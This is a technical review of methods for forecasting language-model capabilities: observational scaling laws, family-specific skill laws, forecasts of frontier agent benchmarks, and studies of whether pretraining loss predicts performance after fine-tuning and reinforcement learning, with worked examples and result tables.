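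A separate curve for each family would allow for these differences, but most families have only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues tried this with two families that have more sizes, Qwen1.5 and OPT. For each family, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

### Three relations

Their method puts each model's capability dimensions into a capability vector, S. It assumes that

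B_i ≈ γ_i · S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

Y ≈ σ(β · S + α)

In the first relation, B_i is the model's score on benchmark i, measured from the average. The dot means multiplying each number in S by a weight and adding the results. In the second, C is training compute and f is the model family. Capabilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but each family has its own slopes θ_f and intercepts ν_f. In the third, Y is the accuracy on a target task that was not used to calculate S. It follows a logistic curve, and the weights β and the constant α are the same for every family.

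If we put the second relation into the third, we get

Y ≈ σ((β · θ_f) log C + β · ν_f + α)

For a single family, this is an ordinary logistic curve of accuracy against compute. Using S lets data from every family help fit β and α. With three dimensions, a target task needs four constants in total, while separate curves for 21 families would need 42.

Predicting a target score from benchmark scores doesn't involve the second relation. Ruan and colleagues later revised their paper to stress that their predictions come from benchmark scores, not training compute. The method can therefore cover GPT-4, whose developer never published its training compute.

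The fit starts with scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, math, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. Ruan and colleagues filled in the few missing scores, extracted three principal components, and fitted the logistic curve to the target task. They did all of this using only the weaker models, then applied the same weights to the stronger ones. However, they chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most experiments, so that choice depended on the test results.

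### Equivalent compute

Capabilities have no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert them into the compute that a reference family would need to match a model. Suppose there is only one dimension, and two families follow these lines:

Family A: S = log10(C) − 22

Family B: S = log10(C) − 21.5

A family B model trained with 10^22 operations has S = 0.5. A family A model needs about 3.2 × 10^22 operations (log10(C) = 22.5) to reach the same S. Because the two lines have the same slope, a family A model always needs about 3.2 times as much compute as a family B model to match it.

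When two families have different slopes, the compute factor between them changes with scale. If another family follows S = 0.5 × (log10(C) − 21), its model trained with 10^22 operations also has S = 0.5, which family A reaches with 3.2 times the compute. Its model trained with 10^24 operations has S = 1.5, which family A reaches with 3.2 × 10^23 operations, or about a third of the compute.

With several dimensions, the target task determines how to combine them. The weighted sum P = β · S + α is a single number for each model. Fitting a line P = w log C + b to the reference family then gives the equivalent compute C̄ of any other model:

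log C̄ = (P − b)/w

The reference family is usually Llama-2, so the line rests on only three models.

A model's equivalent compute depends on the task, because β differs between tasks. Microsoft's Phi-2 took 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train and scores 58% on MMLU, about the same as Llama-30B, which took 12 times as many. But Phi-2 scores 10 points lower on HellaSwag and 29 points higher on HumanEval. The Phi models' apparent efficiency also comes partly from training on text that other models wrote, and the compute figures leave out the compute used to generate that text.

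### How well the method predicted stronger models

The main data cover 77 base models from 21 families. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in their benchmark scores, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family that used one consistent recipe, the logarithm of compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. In a family of three models, two unrelated quantities would fit this well about a fifth of the time, so the result is more convincing for families such as Pythia and OPT, which have eight models each. The second and third components also tended to follow compute within a family, but less closely.

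To test the predictions, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10^22 operations), then predicted the scores of the other 30. This split separates weak models from strong ones but doesn't separate families. For example, Llama-2-7B is in the first group, and the two larger Llama-2 models are in the second.

They began with four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as abilities that appear suddenly: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. With so many models, the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. The capability dimensions predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute or model size did, often from weaker models that scored only slightly above chance. The result did not depend much on the cutoff between weak and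 strong models. Over a range of cutoffs, based on either compute or accuracy, three capability dimensions predicted much better than compute in 7 of 8 comparisons.

Many of the 47 weaker models were already nearly perfect at arithmetic, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff for the arithmetic tests to a quarter of its usual value. For these tests, they also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate S, because its math problems involve the same skills. Few of the weaker models scored above chance on the Persian questions, which left those predictions quite uncertain.

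On another task, writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the predictions captured the general rise in performance but not the shape of the curve. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their eight benchmarks do not cover this skill well.

### Agents and reasoning prompts

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models act as agents, using two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models on each. The forecasts were close to the true scores, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points higher than any model in the fit. But the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard, which is far too few to estimate the typical error. When the researchers held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

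They translated β back into weights on the original benchmarks, found that HumanEval had the largest weight for both agent tests, and concluded that programming ability drives agent performance. This seems plausible, but the weights are too unreliable to show it. In the fitted formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight belongs to XWinograd, a test of what pronouns refer to in several languages. Raising a model's XWinograd score by 10 points would raise its predicted subtraction score from 12% to 81%. Understanding pronouns is very unlikely to matter this much for subtraction. Benchmark scores rise together, so quite different weights can fit the same models about equally well.

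The third kind of prediction concerns techniques that improve a finished model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains solved examples with their reasoning, so the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency goes further by sampling several answers of this kind, here five, and taking the most common result. To find out how much these techniques help stronger models, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve for each way of solving GSM8K problems. Their published formulas give these accuracies:

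| Llama-2-equivalent compute | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^22 | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| 8.4 × 10^23 | 17% | 61% | 66% |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 38% | 92% | 95% |

The first two rows correspond to Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B. Chain of thought adds 11 points for the smaller model and 44 for the larger one, while self-consistency adds little for either. Testing the techniques only on small models would badly underestimate how much chain of thought helps larger ones. The curves predicted the stronger models' performance well with and without the techniques, and better than compute did.

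Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same GSM8K curves using only 12 of the 47 weaker models, chosen to spread widely over the capability dimensions. Predictions from randomly chosen models were much worse, even when there were more of them.

### A test on models that did not exist yet

Anyone who analyzes existing models can adjust the method, knowingly or not, until it fits those models' results. Ruan and colleagues therefore published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them in September on 20 newer models from eight families. The largest, Llama-3.1-405B, was trained with about 450 times as much compute as the cutoff for the original fit.

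The formulas predicted the new models' scores on the BIG-Bench tasks accurately. On GSM8K, they were somewhat off for direct answers but more accurate than predictions based on compute. When the researchers fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks from a newer leaderboard, the method gave reasonable forecasts. They left out two other benchmarks because too few existing models did well on them, and MMLU-Pro because they considered it too easy to predict from MMLU.

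This is good evidence that the relation between standard benchmarks and other tasks carries over to newer models. But several of the new families, including Llama-3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma-2, succeeded families in the original data. The test also used each new model's own benchmark scores, so nobody could have made these predictions before the models existed. Kearns criticizes the method but accepts that it predicts better than laws based on compute or parameter counts.

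### Predicting a larger model from a smaller relative

A developer deciding whether to train a model needs the forecast beforehand. The second relation could supply S for a future model, but fitting a slope and a starting point for each family takes several models. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce this to one. They assume that the slopes are the same for all families and that only the starting point differs:

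skill = α_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N · log D

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and α_f is the family's efficiency at that skill. A logistic or more flexible curve then converts a weighted sum of a few skills into a score on each benchmark.

For example, suppose the shared slopes add 0.9 to a skill when a model grows from 8 to 70 billion parameters with the same training text. We can then forecast the skill of a new family's 70-billion-parameter model from its 8-billion-parameter model alone. If the smaller model has a skill of 0.4, the larger one should have 1.3. In a less efficient family that starts at −0.2, the larger model should reach 0.7.

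The formula also treats parameters and tokens separately, whereas Ruan and colleagues' second relation, if it holds exactly, implies that two models in the same family with the same compute are equally capable. With the formula's last term, the benefit of extra text can increase or decrease with model size.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5. For each family in turn, they fitted the laws to the other families and that family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of its remaining models. Sloth often had lower errors than laws based on compute, including a version of Ruan and colleagues' method adapted to models that haven't been trained yet. It did about as well as, or better than, a variant that fitted every benchmark separately. Describing the 12 benchmarks with a few shared skills therefore lost little information,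 and it leaves fewer constants to fit.

When they used three skills, they named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They call the names subjective, and instruction following was no longer a separate skill when they used two or four skills.

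Maia Polo and colleagues also predicted how much a model gains from repeated attempts at math problems. If a model solves question j with probability p_j, its expected pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p_j)^k over all questions. A model that solves every question 10% of the time has a pass@10 of 65%. If it solves half the questions 20% of the time and the others never, its pass@1 is also 10%, but its pass@10 is 45%. The forecast therefore needs a probability for each question. They estimated these probabilities from the skills of seven smaller models and closely predicted the pass@k curves of three larger ones.

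The method still needs one tested model per family, and a developer's new recipe may have no small version to test yet. For the agent tasks in AgentBench, Maia Polo and colleagues had to drop each family's own starting point to avoid overfitting, which removed the method's main advantage.

### Forecasting the best agents

Governments and developers often want to know what the best model will be able to do next year, whoever makes it. They don't know which family that model will belong to, and a law fitted to an existing family would be too pessimistic, because newer families usually get more from the same compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested release date as a predictor. Release dates reflect both growing compute and better methods, and they are public even for closed models.

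Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Some predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the first principal component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. To make the compute figures comparable, they replaced each with the least compute that would have given the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. They fitted the methods to the older models in a set of 38, then tested them on newer ones. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

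| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from date through the first component worked best. However, few models are the best of their time, so these errors are noisy, and some tests used forecasts only two months ahead. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings because most leading models had a rating but many lacked the benchmark scores.

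In February 2025, researchers predicted how language models would score on three agent benchmarks in January 2026. Their low forecast was for models using a simple program that lets them run commands and edit files. Their high forecast also used the best published results, which often came from programs designed for the benchmark.

On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, the forecasts were 54% and 87%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The high forecast is the fairer comparison, and it was 6 points too high. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1, the forecast was 0.73 and the result was 1.13. Models were expected to reach 1 around December 2026, so they did so at least 11 months early. This was still within the forecast's 95% interval,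 but the interval was wide, from August 2025 to May 2033.

For comparison, participants in a forecasting survey held when the best RE-Bench score was about 0.6 gave median forecasts of 1.1 on RE-Bench and 88% on SWE-bench Verified. Their RE-Bench forecast was far closer, while their SWE-bench Verified forecast was about equally wrong. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, Pimpale and colleagues had predicted 55% and 66%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster than the survey's participants expected.

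A forecast based on dates assumes that progress continues at its old pace, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. Developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning at roughly that time. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. The faster progress may explain why their RE-Bench forecast was too low, though their data for it also came from agents that nobody had tried hard to optimize. It can't explain why the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified exceeded the actual score.

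### The best attainable score for a given compute

Many developers post-train the same base model in different ways, with very different results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this variety to estimate how high a post-trained model can score for a given amount of pretraining compute. It defines the attainable score as the score that 98% of post-trained models with that compute do not exceed. Using the 98th percentile instead of the maximum keeps a few odd results from setting the limit.

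To estimate the attainable score, they fit a logistic curve of score against the logarithm of compute. The fit penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as much as one the same distance below, so the curve lies near the top of the data. Their data cover thousands of models released from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. With 10^24 operations, the attainable score is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark.

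They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. A curve drawn much too high would also pass this test, because all the models would lie below it. The average penalty also depends on how far below the curve the models are, and it was about 21% lower for the logistic curve than for a single limit that ignored compute. So compute helps predict the attainable score, but less than these stable percentages might suggest.

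Math was the main exception. In a separate analysis by model size and date, a 13-billion-parameter model's attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. A developer who used an early math curve to decide how much compute to buy would have bought far too much.

Zhang and colleagues also extracted principal components from their scores. The first three accounted for about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Ruan and colleagues found that the second and third components often follow compute within a family. Both findings can hold if these components rise with scale in some families and fall in others, because the trends can then cancel out in pooled data. In that case, the first component mainly reflects scale, and the others mainly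 reflect what each developer chose to train on.

### What the method cannot place

Ruan and colleagues' method can give a model a capability vector only after the model has been trained and tested. Sloth avoids this requirement only by assuming that families have the same slopes, and forecasts from release dates avoid it only by assuming that progress continues at the same pace.

The benchmarks also have to distinguish between the models. GPT-4 already scored 96% on ARC-Challenge and 95% on HellaSwag, so these tests can hardly separate it from a better model. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the first component stops rising once scores on all its benchmarks reach their ceiling. Newer benchmarks solve this problem but change the components, so researchers have to refit the curves.

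A new ability can fall outside the measured dimensions. Suppose a task depends on remembering what happened over several days of work, and none of the benchmarks test this. Among existing models, those with better memory may also be better at everything else, so the curve fits well. If a developer then improves only memory, the model's benchmark scores and its predicted score on the task stay the same, while its real score goes up. Contamination causes the opposite error, because a model that has trained on benchmark questions gets a capability vector that is too high, and the method then predicts scores on new tasks that the model can't reach. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for this.

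Comparisons of efficiency between families are also weakened by their compute figures, which for most closed models are outsiders' estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes post-training, so pretraining alone took even less. A reply to that post notes that the strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

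Suppose that a family really follows S = log10(C) − 22, but the public estimates of its compute are three times too high. A researcher would fit S = log10(C) − 22.5 and conclude that the family needs three times as much compute as it does. Forecasts for the family's next model still work if its compute is overestimated by the same factor, but if the factor varies between models, the slope is wrong as well. Some estimates of undisclosed compute, as in Epoch AI's database, come from benchmark scores, so using them to fit the relation between compute and scores would be circular. Predictions that go directly from benchmark scores to a target task avoid these problems because they do not use compute.

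## Does pretraining loss predict ability after post-training?

The same base model can get very different scores depending on its post-training, so its loss alone can't determine the final score. But a developer often has one post-training recipe and several base models to choose from. If the base model with the lowest loss always gave the best final model, forecasts from loss would also apply to the models people use.

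### Equal loss, different results after adaptation

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately built models with nearly the same loss. They generated artificial text, for example from a random grammar, so they knew the true probability of every word and could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained models until they had almost reached it. Most of the models were transformers that filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. To test adaptation, they often left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to identify grammatical categories that do not appear in the text.

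The table compares two transformers with 235 million parameters and a lookup table that contains the true probabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil adaptation | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst scores, because a simple classifier can't easily recover the grammar from its word probabilities. Larger transformers also scored 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points higher after adaptation than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

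Liu and colleagues explain these differences by how flat the loss is around a model's parameters. If a model is at a minimum and one parameter moves by a small amount δ, the loss rises by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature. With δ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 if h is 2 and by 0.1 if h is 20. The sum of the curvatures over all parameters is called the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H). If random noise with variance γ² hits every parameter, the expected rise in loss is about

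ΔL ≈ ½γ² · Tr(H)

On a third task, the model with standard training had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7%, while the one with spoiled training had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. Training tends to find flat solutions because each update uses a random sample of text. Even at the lowest possible loss, these updates keep changing the parameters, which on average drift toward flatter solutions. A large network can represent everything a smaller one can, so it has more flat solutions to find.

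In these experiments, the loss had reached its minimum, so further improvement in the models could not lower it. Liu and colleagues could not train models to that minimum on real text. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of Du and colleagues, whose models were still improving and performed similarly when their losses were equal.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a model that is sensitive to such changes may lose some of what it has learned. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on a collection of assistant dialogues, using the learning rate that worked best for each checkpoint.

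The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on standard benchmarks such as ARC. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining did not improve the fine-tuned model.

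Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model might decline only after much more training.

The public checkpoints also came from single training runs, so they differed in their current learning rate as well as in their number of tokens. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and let each complete its own learning-rate schedule. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more this noise raised its perplexity. As pretraining got longer, perplexity after the noise first fell, then rose once the damage outweighed the improvement in the base model. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning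 rate had the same effect.

A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it can also keep the model from learning the new task well. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task each time, longer pretraining eventually worsened results on that task for two of six datasets and perplexity on the original web text for four of the six.

They also worked out why this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Suppose that the network learns a pattern of strength σ and then receives noise. In the simplest version of their analysis, learning the pattern changes the final loss by

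ΔL = (2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. Learning the pattern removes an error of σ², but it also gives the noise something new to damage, which costs 2dγ²σ. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the final loss by 3, and one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04, although it would have helped if nobody had disturbed the network afterwards. Language models are not linear, but this shows how a model can improve steadily and still give worse results after modification.

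### A lower loss from learning-rate decay

Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this lowers the final loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit lasts after fine-tuning. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, some with common decay schedules and others with a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. They then fine-tuned every model on the same mixture of instructions, using the best learning rate they found for each.

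Some of their runs included mid-training, an extra stage on selected high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. The table shows how the models without any decay differed from the best model with decay on each measure.

| Setting | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmark average before fine-tuning | Benchmark average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
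| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The models without decay always had a higher loss and did better after fine-tuning. The improvements are small, and a gain of 0.3 points could easily be chance, since Magnusson and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone can move scores by more than that. But the models without decay beat the best of several competing schedules in all six comparisons.

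The differences in loss, by contrast, are large. Decay can lower the loss about as much as quadrupling compute would, without extra data or parameters. A developer who treated this like a reduction from scaling would expect a better final model, but the final model would be slightly worse.

Yano and colleagues found that the loss around the parameters was two to three times as sharp after decay. Across seven schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, sharpness correlated with the score after fine-tuning at −0.71. With only seven points, two unrelated quantities would correlate this strongly about 7% of the time.

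*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the trade-off. Training updates are noisy because each one is computed from a random sample of text. With less noise, training settles in minima that have a lower loss but are less flat. Lowering the learning rate and using larger batches both reduce the noise, so both should have this effect.

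Flatness seems to be a better guide to how much general ability a model keeps after fine-tuning than to how well it learns the new task. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares eight models fine-tuned with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. Their sharpness had a rank correlation of −0.71 with scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, while loss had a correlation of −0.36. When the researchers varied the length of fine-tuning instead, sharper models did slightly worse on IFEval but better on the task they had trained for.

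Developers can measure this sensitivity before post-training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tested 72 language models with 30 to 600 million parameters, adding increasing amounts of noise to each model's parameters until its loss on held-out text rose by 0.05 or 0.1 nats. The amount of noise a model could take had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a ratio calculated from the model's correct predictions. This makes fragile models easier to identify, but a model that tolerates random noise may not learn well from fine-tuning.

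### Checkpoints that change places

Within a single run, a later checkpoint can also do worse than an earlier one after post-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares checkpoints at 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens. After the same post-training on math, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. But the researchers chose the earlier checkpoint because it had done consistently well on a set of simple tests, and the later one because it had done consistently badly, so a typical pair of neighboring checkpoints would probably differ less.

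Pretraining can also improve a model in ways that its base-model scores don't show. In *No Second Run* (2026), developers gave pretraining checkpoints a short round of fine-tuning to estimate how they would do after full post-training. During two stretches of pretraining, average base-model scores barely changed while scores after fine-tuning kept rising. A set of 23 checkpoints also ranked differently before and after fine-tuning. However, the two averages cover different benchmarks, so some checkpoints would probably have changed places anyway.

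### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning in chess

The clearest evidence that loss does predict ability after post-training comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose chess for *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because small models can learn to play, a computer can check every move, and the researchers control all of the training data. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The tokens give the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check.

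They trained the models in the usual three stages. First, they pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in games people had played online. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with artificial reasoning, in which the model writes out several possible continuations before it chooses a move. Finally, in RL, the model tried more puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

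Shen and colleagues tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, they described the share that a model solves on its first attempt by

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL the compute used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, here 10^20 operations. f is the score at C_ref, and g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

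For example, suppose that one model has f = 40% and g = 5 points, and that another with a lower loss and more pretraining has f = 50% and g = 8 points. The formula gives these scores:

| RL compute | Weaker base model | Stronger base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| 10^19 | 35% | 42% | 7 points |
| 10^20 | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

A comparison after a short RL run would therefore understate the advantage of the stronger base model.

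In the experiment, models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and this correlation strengthened as RL went on. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at 10^16 operations of RL and −0.99 at 10^20. Loss predicted scores after long RL better than scores after fine-tuning alone. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Larger models also improved slightly faster than smaller ones pretrained on the same amount of text.

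Shen and colleagues checked the formula by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. The formula predicted well when given the left-out model's actual pretraining loss. The linear trend in log C_RL can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were already close to that limit and improved more slowly than the formula predicts.

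They also used the formula to estimate how a developer should divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL grew with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28% when it was 680 million. With a small budget, it was better to use nearly all the compute for pretraining, because RL could do little to improve a weak base model.

These results are for the first attempt at each puzzle. When a model had 16 attempts, RL helped much less, and the share of puzzles solved fell slightly in some of the larger models. With 16 attempts, more pretraining could help more than spending the same compute on RL.

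To find out why, Shen and colleagues tracked the probability of individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. A model that becomes more confident in a wrong move will repeat it, which wastes its extra attempts.

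Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with language. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 checkpoints. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and RL on math problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining again improved faster.

This replication is weaker evidence than the chess experiment because all 14 checkpoints came from one run. Loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so anything that changes steadily during training would have predicted the scores about as well. The chess models varied in both size and amount of text. In both experiments, however, the source of the pretraining text and the rest of the recipe stayed the same. A developer therefore cannot use these results to decide whether to prefer a base model with a slightly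 lower loss if it was trained on different text or with a different learning-rate schedule.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some correct answers

RL can reward only answers that the model produces. The algorithm in the chess experiment samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

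*The Coverage Principle* (2025) turns this into a theory. It defines coverage by how much probability the base model gives to good answers, and it shows that coverage affects how well later training and search can work, according to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026). Shen and colleagues say *The Coverage Principle* also proves that learning to predict the next token improves coverage indirectly. This would explain why a lower pretraining loss usually helps RL.

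Average loss is still an imperfect measure of coverage. Suppose that two problems each have one correct solution. Model A has a loss of 7 nats on both solutions, while model B has a loss of 2 on one and 12 on the other. Their average losses are equal, but their chances of finding a solution at least once in 64 attempts are very different:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 6% |
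| B | Over 99.9% | 0.04% |

Model B will almost certainly earn a reward on problem 1, so RL can start there, while Model A will usually earn no reward on either problem. Real problems also have many correct solutions, and the loss on one solution doesn't include the probability of the others.

Drawing many samples measures coverage more directly. Qu cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that models with higher scores after fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after RL. The share of problems solved within many attempts and the loss on held-out examples both predicted the final results much better. But the share of problems solved can mislead when answers are easy to guess.

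### Knowing the steps without finding the solution

Qu tested what a model needs before RL can help it. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, modulo 10. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

Qu gave three small language models different amounts of training, then applied the same RL to all of them. Some had been trained only on F, and others on both operations separately. Some were also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. The table gives the share of new problems they solved on the first attempt, before and after RL.

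| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models trained on F and G separately could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem before RL. Two of them learned nothing from RL, but Gemma improved. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes, which had not shown up on the test problems, were apparently enough to get RL started.

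A success rate above zero was therefore necessary for improvement in this experiment, but it did not determine the size of the improvement. After 100 combined examples, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 started at about the same level but finished at 45% and 31%. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the separate skills improves predictions once coverage is known. The tasks were artificial and the experiment did not compare base models by pretraining loss, so it helps explain why loss can fail to predict ability after post-training, but not how often it does.

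Predicting which real math problems a model will learn to solve is difficult. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied 18 post-training runs from two starting models on up to 1,532 competition problems. Largely the same rarely solved problems improved across runs from the same starting model, so the pattern was not random. The pattern was much less similar between the two starting models, with a rank correlation of 0.25.

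Duan then tried to predict these improvements from what was known before training, including how often the model solved each problem and the probability it assigned to a correct solution. Together, these signals explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one model and 24% for the other. The improvements of a single existing post-trained model predicted them better. Shen and colleagues could predict an average over many puzzles from loss, but this does not mean that results on individual puzzles are predictable.

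### Giving every model the same preparation

Two finished models may score differently on a benchmark because one was trained more on that kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) call this training on the test task. A developer who adds many multiple-choice science questions to the training text will raise scores on science exams, even if none of the added questions appears in the exams. This training may hardly affect the average loss, but it can change how models rank and distort scaling laws that include models from different developers.

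Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove these differences by fine-tuning all models on the same questions before testing them. They used 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, using at most 50,000 questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

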